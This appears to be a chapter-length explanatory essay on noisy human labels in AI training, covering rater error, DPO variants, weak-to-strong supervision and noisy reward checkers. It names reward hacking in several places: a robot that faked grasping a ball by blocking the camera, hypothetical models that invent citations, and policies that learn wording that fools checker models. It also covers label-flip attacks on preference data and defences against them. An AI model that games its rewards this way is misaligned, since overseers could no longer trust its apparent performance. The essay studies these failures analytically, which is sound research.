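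mean squared error = (shared error)² + (personal variance + momentary variance) / number of raters

Suppose raters share an error of 10 points, and their personal leanings and momentary fluctuations have standard deviations of 15 and 20 points. A single rating is typically off by 27 points. The average of 25 raters is typically off by 11, and adding more raters can't bring the error below the 10 points they share.

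Asking the same person twice reveals only momentary errors. Comparing different people also reveals personal leanings. Detecting the errors that raters share takes an expert or some other outside standard, so high agreement between raters is weak evidence that they are right. The workers who relabelled CIFAR-10 images, for example, evidently shared some of their mistakes.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

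Some disagreements have no right answer. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such disagreements from mistakes in Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot answers.

They compared each choice with the scores of eight highly ranked reward models, which are trained on human judgements to score answers. All eight models agreed with the human choice in 37% of cases, four to seven in another 37%, one to three in 19%, and none in 7%. If each model had picked independently at random, all eight would have disagreed with the human choice in only 0.4% of cases, so chance doesn't explain the 7%. But models trained on similar data can share a bias, so disagreement from all eight doesn't prove that the person was wrong.

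Yeh and colleagues therefore had three annotators judge 160 of the comparisons again and explain their answers. This time they could also answer that both responses were good or that both were bad. The table shows the causes the team found for three kinds of unreliable label.

| Cause | All eight models reject the original choice | Both answers are bad | The new annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
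| Clear mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

One user had already settled on board games for a date and asked for other ideas. The original rater clearly made a mistake in preferring an answer that suggested board games again to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. The 64% applies only to cases where all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected the original choice. These cases come from a sample of 40 and imply that such mistakes make up at most about 4.5% of the whole data set. The data set may also contain mistakes that some of the models missed.

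In 94% of the cases where the new annotators disagreed with one another, the reason was a difference in taste, criteria or thresholds rather than a mistake. For example, if a user wants a plan for the afternoon and one answer suggests shopping while the other suggests the zoo, the better answer depends on the user.

The noise rate η is undefined for such questions, because they have no correct label. Training still treats the less common answer as noise. Suppose 30% of raters recognise a remark as a coded insult against their own community and the other 70% see nothing wrong with it. A well-trained filter gives the remark a 30% probability of being harmful and lets it through. Training has cancelled the minority's labels, as the theory predicts, even though those raters are best placed to judge.

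Raters can also disagree because they are answering different questions. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Each rater may be consistent, so asking the same rater again would not reveal the problem. Clearer instructions could fix it, but if raters really differ in their values, the model needs to represent several views.

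Forced choices are another source of error. In the original data collection, raters had to prefer one answer even when they found both bad. If they chose at random, their choices would cancel, but Yeh and colleagues warn that raters may instead fall back on unimportant details. If most raters picked the longer answer, for example, the model would learn to write longer answers. The team recommends adding a "both are bad" option.

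### The argument that shared errors are dangerous

Zack Davis discussed what this means for alignment in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Doomimir argues that raters will make mistakes, and that training will favour systems that exploit those mistakes. Simplicia replies that networks have learned to recognise handwritten digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label remained slightly more common than any wrong one. She asks why biased human ratings wouldn't likewise reduce performance only slightly.

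The dialogue ends before Doomimir answers. In the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth answered by citing item 20 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of "lethalities". Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone, claims there that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best way to predict their ratings is to predict their errors too. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would be fatal.

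The argument has four premises:

1. Human ratings contain errors that follow a pattern.
2. A good enough learner picks up the pattern along with everything else that predicts the ratings.
3. For some kinds of answer, the wrong rating is the usual one.
4. A system that searches for highly rated answers will find the ones that people overrate.

The evidence on framing and on shared errors in image labelling supports the first premise, but the second is disputed. Davis, writing as Simplicia, drew on a distinction the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in 2015 between predicting people's labels and learning what the labels describe. If a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it "apple", a system that predicts people's labels may answer "apple", but a system that has learned what apples look like will not. Davis argued that which kind of system a network becomes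 depends on details such as its pretraining, its regularisation and when training stops, so only experiments can settle the question.

Wentworth, writing as Doomimir, replied that the trick with the $100 is not hard to learn, and that pretraining on the internet makes human weaknesses even easier to learn. He cited a simulated robot trained on human judgements, which learned to hold its hand between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Davis objected that this robot had learned everything from human ratings, whereas a language model learns most of its abilities earlier, by predicting text.

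Wentworth gave hypothetical examples for the third premise. Raters might reward a falsehood that nearly everyone believes. They might also prefer answers with detailed citations that they have no time to check, which would teach the model to invent citations. In both cases η(x) is above 1/2, so more ratings of the same kind would only make the model more confident in the error.

### What the digit experiment can settle

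Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, was more optimistic in the same discussion. He pointed out that in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, networks still did well when the wrong labels tended to be classes easily confused with the right ones. An error such as "label 1s as 7s a large part of the time" is regular and easy to describe. If regular errors were as harmful as item 20 suggests, accuracy should have fallen substantially as they became more common, but it did not over most of the range of error rates.

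Wentworth answered that the correct label was always at least as common as any wrong one, and that accuracy fell to about 50% when a wrong label was equally common. He argued that a network would behave this way if it learned label frequencies and was scored only on its most probable answer. Once the wrong label became more common than the correct one, accuracy should fall to near zero.

Someone objected in a reply that, in another of the experiments, accuracy fell as noise increased even though the correct label was still clearly the most common. Limited data could explain this, because Wentworth's argument applies to a network that has already learned the label frequencies, and noise makes those frequencies harder to learn.

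Wentworth's reading of the experiment is stronger. No wrong label was more common than the right one, so the experiment cannot be evidence against the third premise. It doesn't confirm the premise either, because the premise is about people. Turner's point does show that regularity alone has a limited effect, since a perfectly regular error in the minority barely changed the top answer. He also clarified that he expected labelling mistakes to cause some real problems, and was denying only that such errors are an obvious lethality.

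Even a majority error may do little harm by itself. If most raters are wrong on 3% of questions, a model that always copies the majority loses about three percentage points of accuracy, which is the small reduction Simplicia had in mind. The conclusion that this leads to catastrophe depends on the argument's fourth premise, that a system searching for high ratings will concentrate on that 3%.

### Can a strong model outgrow a weak supervisor?

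Digits with randomly chosen errors are a poor model of human feedback, because the errors have nothing to do with what is hard about an image. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried a closer analogy, in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. They proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, to serve as the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, mistakes included.
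3. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The "ceiling" is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that gave exactly the same answers as its supervisor would recover none of it.

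The strongest student was GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. When the supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019, GPT-4 recovered about 25%. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but over 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size.

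The third task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, is the closest of the three to training on human feedback, and it gave the worst results. Students typically recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. With large gaps between supervisor and student, accuracy peaked and then fell before the student finished one pass through the data. A network usually needs several passes to memorise scattered wrong labels, but it can learn a pattern of errors without seeing any example twice.

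### How many of the student's errors were copies?

Turner cited Burns and colleagues' results as further evidence against item 20. Wentworth used the same results to argue the opposite. Reading approximate values from the published graphs for the language tasks, he reasoned that:

- the supervisor was right about 60% of the time;
- when it was right, the student agreed with it about 90% of the time, so the student made errors of its own on 6% of all questions;
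- when it was wrong, the student agreed with it about 70% of the time, so the student repeated its errors on 28% of all questions.

The student was therefore wrong on 34% of questions, and Wentworth attributed 28 of those 34 points to learning the supervisor's mistakes.

Another participant objected that this counts too many errors as copying. Some questions are hard for both models, and the student would get many of them wrong even if all its labels were correct. A student the same size as its supervisor makes nearly the same errors, and almost none of them are caused by the supervision.

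It is fairer to compare the student with its ceiling, the accuracy it would have reached with correct labels. Suppose that ceiling was 80%. The student scored 66%, so the supervisor's labels would have added 14 points of error, half of Wentworth's estimate, and the student would have recovered 30% of the gap. The supervisor's mistakes would still have caused a lot of error, but less than the 20 points the student would have had anyway.

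Turner also stressed that larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to imitate them. So a better learner does not always copy more errors.

However, that trend may depend on the kind of error. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested supervisors whose mistakes the student could easily predict, and the student copied far more of them. The participant who criticised Wentworth's estimate considered this the strongest reason to doubt that the main results carry over to people. Burns and colleagues similarly warned that human mistakes may be much easier for models to imitate than a small model's mistakes, because models are pretrained on vast amounts of human text.

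### Why copying depends on what the student can fit

*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, an online essay, summarises the theory as saying that a student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without incurring extra error. A simple case makes this exact. Suppose the student is a linear model that could represent the truth, and it minimises the squared difference from the teacher's labels over unlimited data. The student then keeps the part of the teacher's error that its features can express and loses the rest, so

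student's error = teacher's error − misfit

where the misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. If the teacher's mean squared error is 0.10 and the student can't fit 0.07 of it, the student's error is 0.03. If the student can fit everything, the misfit is zero and it gains nothing.

The essay concludes that this kind of improvement should fail when a very strong student has a very weak teacher, because at some point the student will learn the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues' largest students had not reached that point on the language tasks, but on the chess puzzles, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap.

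Stopping training early can have the same effect as a limited set of features, if the errors lie mostly in directions that the student learns slowly. For one family of simple networks, theorists proved in 2025 that an early-stopped student's error can be as small as roughly the square of its teacher's. It can't be smaller than that if the teacher is trained as well as possible. Ignoring constant factors, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01.

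A student can sometimes generalise well even if it fits every label, including the wrong ones. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a simplified model with more parameters than examples, in which the teacher's labels are barely better than guesses. Depending on the conditions, the student either generalises well or does no better than guessing. When it generalises well, it fits the wrong labels through features that hardly affect its predictions on new examples, like the rare word in the mislabelled message.

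In these proofs, the theorists chose the students' features and data. The proofs show what must be true of the errors, but not whether it is true of human errors. EleutherAI, a research group, notes that a student could in principle predict its labels better by modelling the supervisor's inaccuracies as well as the task. A participant in the discussion with Turner and Wentworth suggested that careful early stopping could probably keep stronger students from getting worse, but their performance would level off because training would have to stop sooner and sooner.

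### Which errors cancel?

Asking more people removes errors that are independent across raters. Training removes errors that are independent across similar examples, even when every rater makes the same mistake on the same example. This is how a student can improve on a single supervisor that always gives the same answer to the same question.

| Error | Would more raters help? | Would more examples from the same raters help? |
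|---|---|---|
| Pressing the wrong key | Yes | Yes |
| Misreading a confusing phrase, on messages with nothing else in common | No, if everyone misreads it | Yes |
| One rater's unusual idea of "helpful" | Yes, if others don't share it | No |
| Taking friendly banter in an unfamiliar dialect for abuse | No, if most raters do it | Only until the model recognises the dialect |

Independent errors cancel only if they are also in the minority among the examples that the model treats as alike, because a model learns the most common label even when that label is wrong. Which examples count as alike depends on the model.

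Suppose 5% of friendly banter is in the unfamiliar dialect. Raters mark 70% of that banter as abuse, and 10% of the rest. A small model that can't recognise the dialect treats all banter alike. About 13% of it is labelled "abuse", so the model classifies all of it as harmless, which is correct. A larger model learns to recognise the dialect and starts blocking messages in it, because most of them are labelled "abuse".

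The small model is right because the raters' error is harder to learn than the truth. Stopping the larger model's training early could keep it from learning the error for the same reason, if it learns to recognize banter before it learns to recognize the dialect. More labels from the same raters could make the larger model less accurate on those messages, because they would make the dialect easier to recognize.

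## How much noise can preference training and reinforcement learning tolerate?

Preference training tolerates random errors much as classification does. The better of two answers still gets the higher score on average, but by a smaller margin. Reinforcement learning also tolerates a checker that makes random errors. Both are much less reliable when the errors depend on what the answers contain.

### Learning from comparisons

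People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. Most methods turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 means that raters split evenly, a gap of 1 that 73% prefer A, and a gap of 2.94 that 95% do. A reward model learns these scores by minimising

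−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer the rater preferred and y_l the one the rater rejected. This is two-class cross-entropy with the gap in place of the score.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy π, to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, usually the same model before this stage of training. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

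Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, set out the derivation. The best policy for the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × e^(r/β). The reward therefore equals β × log(π/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels in the gap. Substituting this into the reward model's loss gives

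−log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)])

where every probability is conditional on the prompt x.

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for some disagreement between raters, which helps to measure the gap in reward between two answers. If 5% of raters prefer the worse answer, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94. If every rater preferred the better answer, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so the data would set no upper limit on it.

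### What random flips do to the scores

Now suppose that each recorded choice is flipped with probability η, whatever the answers contain. If p is the true share of raters who prefer A, the recorded share is

(1 − η) × p + η × (1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η) × p

At η = 0.2, a true preference of 95% appears as 77%. The gap that fits 77% is 1.21, about 41% of the true gap. Other gaps shrink by different proportions.

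| True preference | Recorded at η = 0.2 | True gap | Fitted gap | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 | 41% |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

If the flip rate η is below 1/2, the response that most raters prefer in a pair also wins most of the recorded labels. But flips shrink large score gaps more than small ones, which can distort a whole set of scores. Suppose 99% of raters prefer A to B, 90% prefer C to D, and 90% prefer D to B. A's true score is 4.60 above B's, and C's is 4.39 above B's, so A is slightly better than C. With η = 0.2, A's fitted score is only 1.35 above B's, while C's is 2.09 above B's. The model now ranks C above A, even though the recorded majority is correct for every pair that raters compared.

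Comparing A with C directly would reveal the problem. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted order follows the number of wins, and random flips don't change it on average. This doesn't hold when a project compares only a few pairs.

Raters who are merely less decisive do less damage. If their choices follow σ(gap/ω) for some ω above 1, every gap shrinks by the same factor, so the scores keep their relative positions.

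The shrinkage matters less when β is small. Suppose the reference model produces two answers equally often and 95% of raters prefer one of them. At β = 1, DPO makes that answer 19 times as likely as the other with clean labels, but only 3.3 times as likely with the flips. At β = 0.1, the ratio exceeds 100,000 with or without the flips. A reversed order matters far more than a smaller gap. In the example with four answers, the policy should produce A about 7 times as often as C, but it would produce C about 1,700 times as often as A.

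### How many comparisons does training need?

For DPO and two related losses, Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that random flips need not increase the error much. They study a simplified task in which every prompt has the same two possible answers. The prompts form two groups, each clustered around its own direction in the model's internal features, and training stops after a limited number of steps. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error on new prompts stays close to zero as long as

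η ≤ 1/2 − constant × √(log N / N)

where N is the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 makes the last term 2.7 times smaller. When the clusters are looser, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as 1/(1 − 2η)², the same factor as in classification.

Im and Li tested this by fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements, one about a desire to remove safety precautions and the other about a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents who cannot communicate. The model's features separated the two sides of the acausal-trade set more than three times as widely as those of the safety set. Accuracy on the acausal-trade set stayed high up to a higher noise rate, while accuracy on the safety set soon began to fall steadily. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions separated both sets more widely and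 was more robust, while a smaller model was less robust.

The proof assumes that labels are flipped at the same rate for every example. Im and Li expect it to hold with the average rate when the rate varies between examples, but even when the average is low, most choices can be wrong for some group of prompts, such as those in an unfamiliar dialect.

### Losses that allow for flips

Developers who know the noise rate can build it into the loss. The table compares ordinary DPO with three alternatives that Xu and colleagues analyse, using η = 0.2. In the table, p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. The weight is how strongly one comparison pushes the model towards that choice, and a negative weight pushes the model away from it. The last column gives the probability at which training settles, on average, for a pair with a true preference of 95%.

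| Loss | Weight | At p = 0.95 | At p = 0.05 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − p | 0.05 | 0.95 | 77% |
| cDPO | 1 − p − η | −0.15 | 0.75 | 66% |
| rDPO | 1 − p + η/(1 − 2η) | 0.38 | 1.28 | 95% |
| FA-DPO | (1 − p) × (1 − 2η)p/((1 − 2η)p + η) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 95% |

cDPO keeps the model from becoming too confident in any single label, which may limit memorisation, but it shrinks the gap a second time. rDPO recovers the true preference on average. Its weight never falls to zero, however, so a wrong label that training keeps revisiting pushes the model without limit. FA-DPO, which Xu and colleagues propose, also recovers the true preference and gives little weight to labels that look improbable. Like mean absolute error in classification, it therefore learns slowly from correct labels that the model finds surprising.

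FA-DPO can also use a different flip probability for each comparison. A small logistic model estimates this probability from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their text is, and how far apart their current rewards are. After a warm-up period for the logistic model, training alternates between it and the language model.

Recorded choices alone are not enough to separate the preference model from the flip model. If 77% of recorded choices favor one response, the true preference could be 95% with 20% of choices flipped, or 77% with none flipped. FA-DPO can distinguish these cases only by assuming how flips depend on those features. Xu and colleagues prove that minimizing the loss recovers the right preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and that the flip model learns quickly if the preferences are correct. Neither proof covers training that starts with both the preferences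 and the flip probabilities wrong.

The method was tested on Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters. The table shows how often the trained models ranked the better answer higher on clean test comparisons from HH_Golden, a data set with very clear differences between its answers.

| Loss | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 58.6% |
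| cDPO | 99.2% | 93.2% | 82.5% | 73.3% | 60.9% |
| rDPO | 96.8% | 96.7% | 87.8% | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| FA-DPO | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 98.8% |

The flips followed a rule instead of being random. The team used a logistic model to give every comparison a flip probability, then flipped all those above 0.8. This explains why cDPO and rDPO, which assume a single flip rate, did little better than DPO at 30% and 40% flips. The rule also favours FA-DPO, which fits the same kind of logistic model, although the team limited FA-DPO's model to the length features to create some mismatch. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a different data set and 40% flips, FA-DPO scored 78.9% and DPO 65.0%. FA-DPO might be much worse at detecting human errors that depend on meaning instead of length.

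### Guarantees against hostile flips

An attacker could flip the preference labels that do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives guarantees that hold whichever comparisons are flipped, up to K out of N, for policies that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features.

For such a policy, the DPO gradient is −β(1 − p)v for a correct label and βpv for a flipped one, where v is the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected answer. Flipping a label therefore changes the gradient by βv, whatever the policy's current parameters. This lets a defender calculate before training how much damage each flip could do, without knowing which labels are wrong.

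The simplest defence removes the K comparisons with the largest possible damage. The average gradient then differs from the clean one by at most

error from discarding good data + K × s/(N − K)

where s is the largest possible damage from any comparison that remains. When K is 30% of N, the second term is 0.43 × s, so the guarantee is fairly loose. A gentler version reduces the weight of those comparisons instead of removing them.

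Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons and measured the resulting policy's KL divergence from a policy trained with DPO on clean data. They tested a defence that removes high-impact comparisons. When the attack concentrated on those same comparisons, which is the best case for this defence, removal cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attack steered the policy towards a chosen target, the divergence was 0.118 with removal and a penalty on parameter changes, compared with 0.130 with the penalty alone.

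The defender also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence discards good comparisons, including some of the most informative ones. Against smaller attacks, the defence sometimes did more harm than the flipped labels.

### Should comparisons improve the model or its training data?

Language models usually learn from written demonstrations before they learn from comparisons, and both can be unreliable. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) had a small model write the demonstrations and judge the comparisons, and trained a larger model on both. The tasks were mathematics problems, database queries and following instructions safely. The small model's errors came from faulty reasoning, so they were systematic rather than random.

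Training on the demonstrations made the larger model more accurate than its supervisor, though less accurate than it would have been with correct demonstrations. DPO then improved the model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. With perfect comparisons, DPO did improve the model on the mathematics problems.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to β, which limits how much training can change the model. A small β let the model unlearn the errors in its demonstrations, but also let it fit the errors in the comparisons. A large β prevented both the unlearning and the fitting. When the comparisons were unreliable, only a narrow range of β values gave any improvement.

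They propose using the comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead, a method they call iterative label refinement. Each round goes as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it did not train on, where it cannot simply repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask the supervisor to choose between each new answer and the existing demonstration.
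4. Replace at most 15% of the demonstrations, starting with the choices the supervisor is surest of.
5. Train the original model again on the updated set.

A mediocre supervisor can be enough. Suppose, for example, that 40% of the demonstrations and 50% of the new answers are right, independently of each other. Then only the new answer is right in 30% of cases, and only the demonstration is right in 20%. If the supervisor picks the right one 60% of the time in both cases, the replacements gain 18 percentage points and lose 8, which raises the accuracy of the demonstrations from 40% to 50% if we ignore the limit of 15%. A wrong choice spoils one demonstration but does not directly push the model towards whatever the supervisor tends to overrate.

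Refinement beat DPO in all four pairings of task and models, although its gains were below ten percentage points. The supervisor's choices mattered, since performance fell when the team replaced demonstrations with new answers without asking the supervisor. This drop does not follow from the arithmetic above. Ye and colleagues suggest that repeatedly training a model on its own unchecked output degrades it.

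They repeated the comparison with people who had one to two minutes to write each demonstration and up to a minute to make each choice, and refinement again did better than DPO. One person, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped forest in nature. Another person later replaced this with the model's answer, which correctly described a machine-learning method. However, people could still judge these simple answers fairly well, so the study is weaker evidence about tasks that they cannot judge. Ye and colleagues also did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

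### Choosing which comparisons to request

A learner can also choose which pairs to show people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips. They trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

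Their method already allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This makes the recorded preference probability 0.05 + 0.9p, which is the flip formula with η = 0.05.

Disagreement between models can show which pairs are worth asking about, as it does in classification, but flipped answers make each response less informative. Suppose one model predicts that 95% of raters will prefer A and an equally plausible model predicts 5%. One answer gives 0.71 bits of information about which model is right. If 20% of answers are flipped, the predictions for the recorded answer become 77% and 23%, and each answer gives only 0.22 bits. The pair is still worth asking about, but the learner needs about three times as many answers to learn as much.

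*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also chooses comparisons by the information they are expected to provide. A robot first checks which features of the task its human demonstrations left unclear, then asks people to compare movements chosen to clarify those features.

The benefit of active selection depends on where the noise enters. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people who make moral choices by giving weights to different considerations. When noise affected only their answers, the better of two active methods still beat asking random questions, in one test after as few as 20 comparisons. When noise affected the weights themselves, active selection had almost no advantage, because a carefully chosen question is of little use if the person's priorities change before the next one.

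Researchers often test such systems with simulated teachers from B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2021. *RIME* (2024) describes five of them:

- the oracle always prefers the clip with the higher true reward;
- the "equal" teacher calls a tie when the rewards are close;
- the "skip" teacher declines to answer when both rewards are low;
- the "myopic" teacher gives more weight to the end of each clip;
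- the "mistake" teacher flips the right answer with a fixed probability.

Only the mistake teacher matches the random-flip model. The myopic teacher makes a systematic error, and asking it more questions would teach the learner to value good endings. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the mistake teacher's fixed probability of error with one that depends on the two clips. People may err because two clips look alike or because they miss a small detail. Confusing two clips of nearly equal value does little harm, but missing a detail can reverse the order of clips with very different rewards.

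Several methods try to filter out wrong labels. *TREND* (2025) trains three reward models at once, and each selects the comparisons whose labels best fit its predictions and passes them to another model for training. This relies on wrong labels fitting the predictions worse than correct ones, as they do early in training when errors are random. Active selection works against such a filter because it requests labels for comparisons on which the models' predictions are uncertain, and even correct labels for those will often fit poorly.

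### When the reward itself is wrong

Some tasks need no human comparisons, because a program can check the answer. Developers train language models on mathematics and code this way, with a reward of 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails. Checkers make mistakes too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 38% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were correct, and that it often rejected them because of their format. The paper also cites language models that, when used as checkers, accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that began with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step".

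Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b. If R is the true reward, the expected recorded reward is

a + (1 − a − b) × R

The policy gradient is the average of R × ∇log π over the policy's own answers. The average of ∇log π alone is zero, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one. Adding the constant a to every reward therefore doesn't change the expected gradient, which is (1 − a − b) times the clean one. It keeps its direction as long as a + b is below 1 and neither rate depends on the question or the answer. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the expected gradient is 70% as long as the clean one.

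Individual rewards can still be wrong. If the model solves a hard question in 2% of its attempts, this checker accepts a correct answer in 1.6% of all attempts and a wrong answer in 9.8%, so 86% of the rewarded answers are wrong. Correct answers still receive a higher reward on average, but it takes many attempts to detect the difference.

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for a verifier with false-positive rate a and false-negative rate b. The first replaces the recorded reward R̃ with (R̃ − a)/(1 − a − b), which equals the true reward on average. The second, forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate. It gives an accepted answer a weight of b and a rejected one a weight of b − 1. By their own formula, uncorrected noise shortens the expected gradient without changing its direction, although they say that the noise biases it. The forward weights equal the recorded reward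 minus the constant 1 − b, so they don't change the expected gradient.

Any benefit must therefore come from other parts of training. The usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. If only one answer in 16 passes, it gets a weight of 3.9, whereas each passing answer gets a weight of 1 if half of them pass. A single false positive on a hard question can have a large effect. Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after this rescaling, which would otherwise cancel them, so their comparison with ordinary GRPO changes both the scaling and the treatment of noise.

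In one experiment, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected right answers at a rate that depended on their format, 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 20.3% of problems before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training and 31.9% after training with forward correction. Right answers in every format still earned more on average than wrong ones, and the correction did not adjust for format. The uncorrected model's decline therefore probably came more from unstable training than from a change in the gradient's direction.

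In another test with a larger model, training with a rule-based checker raised the average from 25.2% to 41.1%, but training with a language model as the checker raised it only to 29.6%. On a Llama model, the language-model checker lowered the average from 12.6% to 8.7%. Language-model checkers may do worse because they accept wrong answers with particular wording, and training can teach a policy to use that wording.

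### Wrong answer keys

A checker can also work perfectly but use a wrong answer key. If the right answer is 12 and the key lists 10, every correct attempt fails and every answer of 10 passes. For those two answers, a and b are both 1, so 1 − a − b is −1.

In reinforcement learning, the harm from a wrong answer key depends on whether the model ever gives that wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a classifier learns from every wrong label, whereas reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the model produces. If the key wrongly says 847 and no attempt gives 847, every attempt gets zero reward and the question has no effect. But if the key wrongly says 10 and the model often answers 10, training makes that mistake more common.

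*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the more harmful case by replacing correct answer keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the keys wrong, test results in most settings stayed close to those with clean keys. Above 30%, results depended on the model and the subject. Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong keys in mathematics and science, but on graph problems both Qwen and Llama got worse at 50%.

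Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute more extreme claims, including an earlier study's report that training with only wrong answer keys came within 5% of training with correct ones. They rechecked that study's data and removed the 16% of problems whose "wrong" keys were or might have been right. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, it scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct keys, and no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes, and it earned two and a half times as much reward from them as from correct keys.

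The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that there is no safe level of noise. But their largest test has 500 questions, and chance can shift a score on a test that size by about 2 points, so the drop at 10% is uncertain. Their results are compatible with those for 30% wrong keys if "close" allows for a drop of a few points.

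Keys chosen at random did more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its level before training. This is surprising if a key that the model never matches has no effect. GRPO's scaling may explain the damage, because it gives a rare accidental match a very large weight. *From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025) describes another problem in models that handle images and text. Training on wrong labels can make a model's attempts more alike, and under GRPO a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward.

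With 50% of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five methods meant to improve training, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction with the true noise rates. None clearly beat ordinary GRPO, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training with clean keys. A correction based on constant error rates does not identify which keys are wrong.

Zhu and Kang also tested real human errors. BIRD, a widely used data set, pairs questions with database queries that people wrote to answer them. They found and corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 randomly sampled pairs. Five large models trained on the original pairs scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. Having one person correct each faulty pair and another check the correction reliably closed this gap, but forward correction did not.

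## Is tolerance on average enough when rare mistakes matter?

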